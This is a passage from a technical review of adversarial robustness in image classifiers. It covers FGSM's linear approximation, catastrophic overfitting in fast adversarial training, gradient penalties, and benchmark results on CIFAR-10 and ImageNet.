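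One downward bend can turn a predicted rise into no rise at all. Let the true class have a constant logit of 0, and let its only competitor have the logit

z = −0.5 + 20x − 40 max(0, x − 0.05)

| x | Competitor's logit | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.474 | correct |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.974 | wrong |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.474 | correct |

From x = 0, the linear estimate of the increase in loss for an FGSM step of 0.1 is 0.755. The actual increase is zero because the step passes over an interval of misclassified inputs and lands beyond it. PGD with steps of 0.02 stops inside that interval and finds a misclassified input.

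The number of bends a step crosses is a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimate. If a step crosses 100 bends and each changes the slope by 1% of its original value, up or down at random, the final slope typically differs from the original by only 10%.

### Counting linear regions

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for locating every bend in a network's output along the line between two inputs. The input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate along the line, so a division gives the point where it crosses zero. These points cut the line into pieces on which the first layer is linear. The same calculation is then repeated on each piece for the second layer, and then for each later layer. The method often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

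Researchers counted the linear regions along the line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version, and along a line of the same length in a random direction. The FGSM line contained many bends, so the two images did not lie in one linear region. In one comparison of ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as the random line, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The median ratio was 1.22 for PGD-trained networks and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, a method that trains on guaranteed bounds for the network's outputs.

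Sotoudeh and Thakur's results rule out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. They also mean that Dou and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that FGSM doesn't lower the loss if no unit switches, rarely applies to real attacks. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the explanation's basic assumption, but Goodfellow and colleagues needed only a weaker claim, that networks behave linearly enough for a linear perturbation to damage them.

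Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the estimate could be accurate despite many small bends. To check, they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in every region along the FGSM line, weighting each region by its length. The average error was more than 250%, which they take as further evidence against the linear explanation.

This figure is hard to interpret. If the comparison used gradients of the loss, as FGSM does, saturation alone could produce it. For example, with two classes, exactly linear logits and a step that reduces the margin from 3 to 0, the factor 1 − p_y starts at 0.047 and averages 0.215 over the step. The average error is then about 350%, even though the gradient never changes direction. A gradient error affects the attack only if it changes the slope along the step. The true rise is exactly the average of g(x + tδ)·δ as t goes from 0 to 1, so measuring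 this slope would test the linear estimate directly.

In the same experiments, robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer regions along a line than ordinary ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions make a network more robust or whether robust training happens to reduce their number.

### How steady the gradient is

A more direct measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a slightly altered copy. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, add uniform random noise of at most 1/255 (one brightness step) to each pixel and average the cosine over several noisy copies. They call this average local gradient consistency.

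| Network | Data | Training | Average cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.85 | 32° |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ordinary | 0.64 | 50° |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | ImageNet | ordinary | 0.90 | 26° |
| Swin-B, a transformer | ImageNet | ordinary | 0.36 | 69° |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | PGD | 0.98 | 11° |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | robust | 1.00 | near 0° |

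The ImageNet averages use 200 images and five noisy copies of each, and vary by about 0.02 from run to run. All the robust networks measured had values between 0.98 and 1.00, while the ordinary ones varied widely. Jiang and Chen suggest that Swin-B's low value comes from the way it divides an image into shifting windows, which may make the gradient jump.

For an l2 step, the cosine is also the share of the linear gain that an attacker keeps by using the gradient from a neighbouring point. An attacker on the ordinary ResNet-50 would keep about 64% of the gain. Losing the rest does little to protect the network, because on a large photograph a step along the gradient typically has hundreds of times the effect of random noise. Ordinary networks are thus easier to fool, even though their gradients are less steady. Near-linearity makes a one-step attack accurate, but it doesn't make a network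 vulnerable unless the gradient is also large compared with the margin.

The measurements cover only a small neighbourhood. A budget of 8/255 is eight times the size of the noise, and an attack step changes all pixels in a coordinated way, so it can switch many units that the noise doesn't. A cosine of 0.98 under this test doesn't guarantee that the gradient stays steady over a full FGSM step.

Unsteady gradients affect transfer attacks. Input diversity, a common technique, randomly shrinks and pads the image before computing each gradient. With a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, it raised the average success rate against four other networks from 44.0% to 58.6% when the attacker computed gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the attacker used a robust ResNet-50. As a candidate mechanism, Jiang and Chen propose that the random changes average out noise in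 an ordinary network's gradient, whereas a robust network's gradient has little noise to remove, so the resizing only distorts it.

### Training on single steps

The linear estimate also underlies the fastest form of adversarial training. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on the average of two losses, one at the original image and one after an FGSM step:

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε sign(g))

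This adversarial training cut the FGSM error on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. With a larger network of 1,600 units per layer, the error on unaltered digits averaged 0.78%, compared with 1.14% without it.

The 17.9% error rate measures the adversarially trained network's resistance to FGSM alone. Adversarial examples computed on the original network caused a slightly higher error rate on the trained one, 19.6%. An attacker with full access to a network should normally do better than one who uses examples from another model, so this 2014 result was an early hint that the trained network's own gradient had become less useful to an attacker.

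This can happen because the training objective includes the loss only at x and at one other point, whose location depends on the network's own gradient. Training can lower the loss at that second point by making the network stable throughout the budget, or by bending the loss so that the step ends where the loss is low. In the example with one bend, the loss after the FGSM step equals the loss at x, and training on that example would not correct the error between those two points. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Each update therefore treats the perturbation as fixed, without accounting for how the attack will change when the weights do.

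Single-step training became popular in 2020, when Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter added a random start. For each training image, their method

- draws a starting perturbation uniformly between −ε and ε for every coordinate,
- computes the gradient at that starting point,
- takes a sign step from there and clips the total perturbation to the budget,
- and updates the weights to lower the loss at the result.

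This takes two backward passes per update, while training on ten-step PGD takes eleven.

A random start spreads the training examples through the allowed region. In the example with one bend, plain FGSM always lands at x = 0.1. With a random start and a step of 0.1, a quarter of the draws land in the misclassified stretch between 0.025 and 0.075, so training can correct the errors there. The random start also weakens the attack. If the gradient's signs stay the same and the step size equals ε, each coordinate reaches the edge of the budget only half the time, and the average linear gain is 75% of FGSM's.

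### How robustness collapses

Wong and colleagues also described a failure now called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through single-step training, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero, often within one epoch (one pass through the training set), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. A random start can prevent this at moderate perturbation budgets but not reliably at large ones.

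Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion responded in 2020 with a penalty on misaligned gradients, known as GradAlign. It adds a multiple of

1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))

to the training loss, where η is random noise that fills the whole budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way at both points. Minimising it requires the derivative of an expression that already contains gradients, which makes each update considerably more expensive.

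Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse at a finer scale by saving the weights every 100 batches. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

The cosine between the training attack's direction and that of a PGD attack first falls from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. The robustness then disappears over about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints in the main run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and the cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00, but accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The images with the smallest margins tend to fail first. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median such image.

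After the collapse, a weak multi-step attack can be as misleading as FGSM. The network's robust accuracy was 86% under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255, but ten steps defeated it. Three steps can cover at most 6/255, which is less than the 8/255 budget.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. This pattern matches the example with one bend, in which a shorter step succeeds and a longer one passes over the error. They call it epsilon overfitting because the network resists steps of some sizes and fails at others.

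### Falling losses and better step sizes

One explanation for the collapse involves training examples whose loss the attack step lowers. Lin (2025) calls them abnormal adversarial examples in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis that includes work first published in 2023. For a plain FGSM step in a ReLU network, every such example must have crossed into another linear region, because the softmax part of the curvature never reduces the rise in loss. According to Lin, training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. In a run with random starts and a budget of 16/255, the collapse came in the ninth epoch. Adding a loss term that suppresses abnormal examples prevented it.

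Timing suggests that abnormal examples result from an earlier change. Teymourian and colleagues tracked several warning signs in one run. Gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at about batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples changed later than the alignment did, but it could still drive the later stages of the collapse.

Their alignment measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the gradient at the start of the attack step and the gradient at its end. Single-step training already runs both backward passes, so the measure needs almost no extra computation. For a step of size α in the direction v, the gradient changes by about αHv. Only the part of this change at right angles to g turns the gradient, so

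1 − PertAlign ≈ ½ α² (length of the part of Hv at right angles to g)² / ‖g‖₂²

With two classes, the softmax part of Hv is parallel to g and drops out, so a fall in PertAlign indicates curvature in the logits. In a ReLU network the formula is only a rough guide, because the measured cosine includes the effect of the network's kinks, which H at a single point omits.

Teymourian and colleagues also use the two gradients to choose a step size. Let s be the vector of signs of g. If the loss along s is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate, from ‖g‖₁ at the start to s·g′ after a step of size α, where g′ is the new gradient. When the slope falls, it reaches zero at

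α* = α / (1 − s·g′ / ‖g‖₁)

This step raises the loss most. In the example with one bend, the slope after a step of 0.1 is exactly the negative of the initial slope, so α* is 0.05, the location of the peak, although a quadratic curve will rarely match a bent line so well.

Their training method, SORA (second-order adaptive), replaces α in the numerator with a fixed 0.02 and averages the slope ratio over recent batches. It caps the step at twice the budget, so with a budget of 8/255 it shortens the step only when the final slope is less than about 68% of the initial one. Each coordinate then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*. The method needs no extra pass through the network.

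They tested it at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, and on 100 classes of ImageNet:

| Training method | PathMNIST, no attack | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, no attack | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| Larger random noise (N-FGSM) | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| Suppressing abnormal examples | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
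| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, suppressing abnormal examples did not prevent the loss of robustness. Plain FGSM training also gave low accuracy on unaltered images, unlike in Pan's run, where that accuracy rose during the collapse.

On PathMNIST, most of SORA's benefit came from adapting the step size to the curvature. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.56% for the full method, 45.35% without the random step sizes and 17.23% without the calculated step size. This fits the derivation better than the broader claim that varied perturbations prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA kept the step at its maximum after the first few batches, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect.

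### Changes in the weights

Other researchers look for the cause in the network rather than in the attack step. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain pattern. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern that reveals the true class. A network trained on them can learn to classify images by this pattern, which works on FGSM examples but fails on any others.

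They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, random starts and a budget of 16/255. Without the remedy, the final network's accuracy was 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. They then kept a running average of the sign perturbations for each class and added a term to discourage perturbations that resemble it. With this term, accuracy under PGD was 33.99%. The result is consistent with a shared pattern for each class, but the term might also help by making the perturbations more varied.

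In the collapsed network, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely. This is harder to reconcile with the shortcut, because perturbations that reveal the true class must differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues reply that the pattern revealing the class is weak and makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

Methods for removing backdoors repaired collapsed networks. After one epoch of training all layers on unaltered images, single-step training continued without collapse in all three runs. Retraining only the first few layers failed in all three. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return after such repairs. For a longer-lasting remedy, they penalise weights that are unusually far from the average size in their layer, because collapsed networks contain more such weights. With this penalty, accuracy was 36.21% under ten-step PGD and 15.70%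 under AutoAttack, and none of the three runs collapsed. In a separate test on ordinary training, the penalty increased the running time from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes.

Pan describes the change in the weights as a drift that barely changes the training loss. As evidence, Pan compared the current network with one that used a running average of the weights, in which recent values count slightly more than older ones. In the FGSM run, the averaged network kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under ten-step PGD while the current network collapsed. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so minimizing that loss does little to move the weights back.

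The proposed remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. This drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it was at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of collapsing runs. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch too late and led to 7.94%.

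This remedy doesn't work for plain FGSM training, the kind of run that revealed the drift, because the running average eventually drifts as well. Pan's argument that averaging cancels the drift assumes that the drift is random, with no preferred direction, and Pan accepts that plain FGSM training violates this assumption. Pan applies the remedy to a different single-step method, which also penalises differences between the logits of the original and the altered image.

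### Comparing the remedies

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255. Pan took all the results except the last row from an existing benchmark of fast training methods. The ranges are standard deviations between runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
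| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| Suppressing abnormal examples | 47.38 ± 0.18 | 22.74 ± 1.17 | 8.74 ± 11.65 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark uses the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which normally comes before the collapse. Stopping early is therefore a partial remedy, though the network misses the rest of its training.

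Pan's method took 1.05 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about 2 hours for PGD training. The resets contributed less to these scores than they appear to in the table. They occurred in one of four runs on CIFAR-10 and never on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and the average accuracy was 29.1%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

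GradAlign does well in this table at 8/255, but when Zhao and colleagues trained with it at 16/255, it collapsed in all three runs, with accuracy of 69.51% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. Pan's comparison does not include SORA or the penalty on unusual weights, so their scores can't be ranked against the others.

The explanations conflict most directly over what the training perturbations do after the collapse. Pan argues that they have no effect, so the network is in practice training on unaltered images. If so, removing the perturbations should change little. Yet Zhao and colleagues restored stable training by removing them for one epoch, which suggests that the perturbations still contain something the network uses. The two experiments differ in budget and in the use of random starts, so repeating Zhao and colleagues' repair on Pan's saved weights would make the comparison fairer.

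Both accounts of the weights could also be right, if the unusual weights lie along the direction of the drift. Neither paper tests this. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a 2025 paper, reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. The network's score for these features drops to 2.1 as robust accuracy approaches zero, but their disappearance could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

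## Training a model to have smaller or better-behaved gradients

Adversarial training changes a network's gradient indirectly, by lowering the loss at inputs that an attack has altered. For small perturbation budgets, it is nearly the same as a gradient penalty, which changes the gradient directly by adding the size of g to the training loss.

### From altered inputs to a penalty

The 2014 training method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which gives equal weight to original and altered images, extends to any norm. It then lowers

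½ L(x) + ½ L(x + δ)

where δ is the best linear step within the budget. To first order, δ raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of g. Substituting this gives

L(x) + (ε/2) × (dual norm of g)

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out two special cases: training on FGSM examples amounts to penalising the l1 norm of g, and training on l2 steps amounts to penalising its l2 norm. The l2 penalty is of the kind that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991 as "double backpropagation", hoping that a network less sensitive to its input would be more accurate on new data. If training uses only the altered images, the weight of the penalty doubles from ε/2 to ε.

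The weight updates also agree to first order. To reduce the penalty, training needs the derivative of g with respect to the weights, so the software has to backpropagate through the backward pass itself. This second pass gives the method its name. FGSM training gets approximately the same information from two ordinary weight gradients:

∇_θ ‖g‖₁ ≈ (∇_θ L(x + εs) − ∇_θ L(x)) / ε, with s = sign(g) held fixed

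Holding s fixed loses nothing here, because a small enough change in the weights leaves the signs of all nonzero entries unchanged.

### Where the two methods agree and where they part

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 by comparing networks trained with penalties to networks trained on altered images. They plotted gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy against training strength. The curves for l-infinity training closely matched those for the l1 penalty, and the curves for l2 training matched those for the l2 penalty. After the researchers rescaled the budgets to allow for the number of pixels, all four sets of curves nearly coincided.

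The choice of norm made little difference because the average l1 and l2 norms of g rose and fell together. This is expected if the entries of g behave like independent random numbers of similar size. For normally distributed entries and 3,072 coordinates, the l1 norm would stay at about 44 times the l2 norm.

Training on seven-step PGD examples also gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The attack in this test had a very small budget, however, and the agreement weakens as the budget grows. The original three-class example shows why:

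| ε | Average of the two losses | Loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.441 | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.546 |

With ε = 0.5, the FGSM step changes the predicted class, and the loss increases by more than twice the linear estimate. The penalty depends only on the gradient at x, so it underestimates the increase. In a deep network, curvature in the logits can add further error in either direction.

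A gradient penalty avoids one weakness of single-step adversarial training, which trains on the perturbed input at the end of the step. In catastrophic overfitting, the loss curves so that the network classifies that input correctly but misclassifies others nearby. A gradient penalty uses no such end point, although a network can still lower the penalty without becoming more robust.

### Penalising the loss or the logits

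Because the loss gradient g contains the factor 1 − p_y, a network can shrink g either by flattening the logits around x or by becoming more confident. Only flattening the logits necessarily helps against an attacker who uses the margin.

Take two classes, linear logits and a difference vector of length 1. One image has a margin of 1 and another a margin of −1, so both are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the boundary in place but changes the gradients:

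| Multiplier | Length of g, correct image | Length of g, misclassified image | Length of the difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 2.858 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 10.0 | 10 |

Once a correctly classified image's margin exceeds 1.28, scaling up the logits further shrinks its gradient. This threshold is the two-class value of t* in the T-MIFPE calculation, which maximises the same expression. Scaling up the logits increases both the loss and the gradient of misclassified images. That increase in loss limits how far training scales up the logits, unless the network classifies all its training images correctly.

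A small g does not guarantee robustness. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. Ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 caused errors on all but 0.25% of them. On that 0.25%, the average l1 norm of g was 0.030, compared with 3,021 on the rest. Yet AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so those images were not robust either. Their gradients were most likely so small because the network classified them with high confidence.

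Penalising the Jacobian J removes the factor 1 − p_y, so the penalty stays in force on confident images. But it has weaknesses of its own:

- It also penalises changes that all the logits share, which have no effect on the probabilities.
- A network can reduce it by shrinking all its logits, which doesn't move the boundaries either. The cross-entropy loss limits this, because it rises on correct images when their margins shrink.
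- Computing all of J takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for a typical ImageNet classifier, unless the software samples or approximates the rows.

The cross-Lipschitz penalty, which Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko introduced in 2017, solves the first problem by penalising the gradients of differences between logits. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that at high strengths it gave a much worse trade-off than adversarial training or penalties on g. This is possibly because it flattens the differences between logits even for classes that an attack is unlikely to reach, whereas the loss gradient gives those classes little weight.

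The distance to the boundary depends on the ratio of a logit gap to the length of a difference vector. A penalty on g or J can rescale the gap and the length without changing their ratio, so neither penalty measures the distance.

### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

Roth and colleagues connect multi-step adversarial training to J rather than g. In their version, the attack tries to move the logits as far as possible from their original values. It measures this movement with an lq norm and limits the perturbation with an lp norm. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ, so the largest possible movement is

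ε × (largest value of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1)

The expression in brackets is the (p, q) operator norm of J. Adding the movement of the logits to the training loss therefore penalises this norm at every training image. Roth and colleagues call this penalty data-dependent because J differs between images.

When p and q are both 2, the operator norm is J's largest singular value. The power method finds it by multiplying a vector by J, then by Jᵀ, rescaling the result and repeating. In the three-class example, starting from (1, 0), the first round gives the direction (3, −1) and the second gives (20, −9), which is within about 2 degrees of the exact direction, (2, −1). The operator norm is 2.65.

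PGD performs the same two multiplications, since a forward pass multiplies a small perturbation by J and a backward pass multiplies by Jᵀ. It becomes the power method in the limit of very large steps, where each new direction replaces the old perturbation instead of adding to it.

The equivalence requires that the network be piecewise linear, that the attack compare the original and altered logits, and that the perturbation stay within one linear region so that the linearisation is exact. Ordinary adversarial training fails the second condition because it uses cross-entropy with the true label. At common perturbation sizes it usually fails the third too, since even a single FGSM step tends to cross many regions.

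The operator norm can also change when J changes in a way that doesn't affect the probabilities. In the example, adding the vector (5, 7) to all three weight vectors raises the operator norm from 2.65 to 16.1 but leaves every probability the same.

In experiments, Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations align with the dominant singular vectors of J, and that adversarial training reduces its singular values. Both adversarial training and their direct penalty made networks much more linear near the data. These results support a connection with J, but they don't show that the exact equivalence holds for standard training.

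Earlier methods penalised the largest singular value of each layer's weights. The product of these values is an upper bound on the singular values of J at every input, but the bound can be very loose. Roth and colleagues give the example of an ideal classifier that is flat around the data and steep in the empty space between classes. A global penalty would discourage this harmless steepness, but a data-dependent one mostly would not. The data-dependent penalty requires about as much computation as PGD training.

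### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

For years, gradient penalties looked much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a far better result with Swin-B, a transformer with smooth activation functions. Starting from a network that already classified ImageNet well, they trained it on original images only, with the loss

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖g‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the network's inputs. The penalty's weight relative to the cross-entropy term is 1.5ε, three times the ε/2 used in half-and-half training. The table compares this network with one trained normally and one trained with three-step PGD at 4/255.

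| | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Three-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.00% | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 0.00% | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.00% | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| Network passes per batch | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Seconds per batch | 0.75 | 1.85 | 2.94 |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training with 63% of the computation. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the perturbation budget rose, which is consistent with the first-order derivation. The gap at small budgets might have been larger if the PGD network had been trained specifically for them. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering the cross-entropy weight to match, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 by 0.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

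Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the result, because AutoAttack doesn't rely on the cross-entropy gradient alone, and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell towards zero as the perturbation budget increased.

Smooth activations turned out to be essential in these experiments. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives, and trained each version in both ways. The table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

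| Activation | Gradient penalty | Three-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

The derivative of the penalty doesn't account for the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, so an update that should reduce the penalty can fail to do so. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues successfully trained ReLU networks with gradient penalties on CIFAR-10, so the problem may depend on the strength of the penalty or the size of the task.

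Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried to improve the direction of the gradient without limiting its size. The gradient was strongest in flat areas of the image in ordinary networks and along edges in robust ones. Training the gradients of individual logits to follow the edges gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.02% at 4/255, about 60% of the accuracy from PGD training. The same approach did not work well on the loss gradient.

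### Current results for adversarial training

Three-step PGD training is still used on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four networks trained this way at 4/255 as its main robust classifiers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the accuracy of an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger relative of Swin-B, at 59.56% under AutoAttack and 78.53% without an attack.

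For CIFAR-10, the public leaderboard RobustBench reports AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. Its entries in April 2026 included:

| Method | Network | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Local linearisation | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
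| Curvature regularisation | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% |

Local linearisation penalises the difference between the loss and its straight-line approximation, and curvature regularisation penalises changes in the gradient over a short step. Both go beyond penalising the gradient g at a single point. Local linearisation nearly matched TRADES, but curvature regularisation scored well below the 52.48% reached by the best adversarial training on a ResNet-18 without extra data.

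The last method in the table trains the Jacobian to look like a natural image. Its near-zero score shows that a network can have meaningful-looking gradients without being robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained 35.02% with edges, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which pattern the gradient has to follow and how training enforces it.

The leading entry's advantage over older methods comes partly from a much larger network and far more data. RobustBench doesn't list how much computation each entry used for training, so its scores can't show which method is most efficient. The Swin-B experiment gives a fairer comparison of gradient penalties and PGD training because both used the same network and dataset and mostly the same training recipe.

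### Large learning rates and stable explanations

Some methods influence the input gradient without a penalty or altered images. One is to raise the learning rate, which scales each weight update. Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle where the loss's curvature with respect to the weights exceeds roughly 2/η, so a large learning rate favours flatter solutions.

Flatness in the weights is related to flatness in the input because the first layer multiplies the two together. Let W be the first layer's weight matrix and *a* the gradient of the loss with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to W is then *a*xᵀ, while the input gradient is Wᵀ*a*. It follows that

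‖g‖₂ ≤ (length of the gradient with respect to W) × ‖W‖ / ‖x‖₂

A small weight gradient therefore limits the input gradient, provided that the weights don't grow too large.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) extend this kind of link to curvature in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They prove that a larger constant learning rate leads, on average and approximately, to a smaller maximum curvature of the loss with respect to the input. The proof assumes that training is stable and close to convergence, and that the loss has second derivatives everywhere, which, strictly speaking, excludes ReLUs. It also assumes that a ratio similar to ‖x‖²/‖W‖², summed over the layers, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

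The aim is to stabilise explanations, the maps of g that show which pixels influenced a prediction. On a small subset of ImageNet, a large learning rate made these maps harder to manipulate in a ResNet-50 and a transformer. An explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as much computation. The benefit often did not carry over to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights.

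A model's predictions can be easy to change even when its explanations are stable. The 2014 logistic regression model had a fixed gradient direction for each label, yet FGSM fooled it on nearly every digit. Testing whether large learning rates improve robust accuracy would require attacks that try to change the predicted label, not just the explanation.

### Hard examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove for a two-class linear model that adversarial perturbations widen the difference in gradient size between easy and hard training examples. Their formula uses the gradient with respect to the weights, but the factor 1 − p_y has a similar effect on g. If a perturbation lowers each example's margin by 1, the factor rises from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard example with an initial margin of 0.5, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for an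 easy one with an initial margin of 4.

On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images. A larger training budget considerably increased the average length of the residual for the hard images but barely increased it for the easy ones. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the PGD-trained network began to fit the hard images, and its robust accuracy on test images fell. They conclude that the network was memorising the hard images rather than learning patterns that apply to other images.

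Label smoothing moves some of the label's weight from the true class to the others, so the residual reaches zero at a finite margin. For example, with ten classes and label weights of 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others, training stops enlarging the margin at log 91, or about 4.5. One version of the method smooths the hardest examples most.

Lee and colleagues report that smoothing improves robustness. Smoothing also changes the scale of the logits, so attacks on the cross-entropy loss alone can't show how much of the gain is real. Margin-based, transferred and gradient-free attacks would be more informative.

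### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the network drew a class at random and received a reward of 1 if that class was correct. Half of the draws followed the network's own probabilities, and the other half gave every class an equal chance.

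This resembles ordinary cross-entropy training. With ten classes, the network draws the true class with probability 0.05 + 0.5p_y, and the loss is −log p_y when it does and zero otherwise. The average update is therefore the cross-entropy update multiplied by 0.05 + 0.5p_y. Hard images, where p_y is low, receive as little as one eleventh of the weight of easy ones, and the random draws add noise to the updates.

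The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a six-layer network under four tests. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack changes random squares of the image without using gradients. The last column shows accuracy on PGD examples computed on the supervised network in the first row.

| Training | PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | Examples from the supervised network |
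|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.00% | 15.42% | 11.60% | 5.81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.77% | 16.71% | 11.96% | 8.29% |
| Supervised, adversarial | 4.96% | 24.87% | 19.55% | 9.53% |
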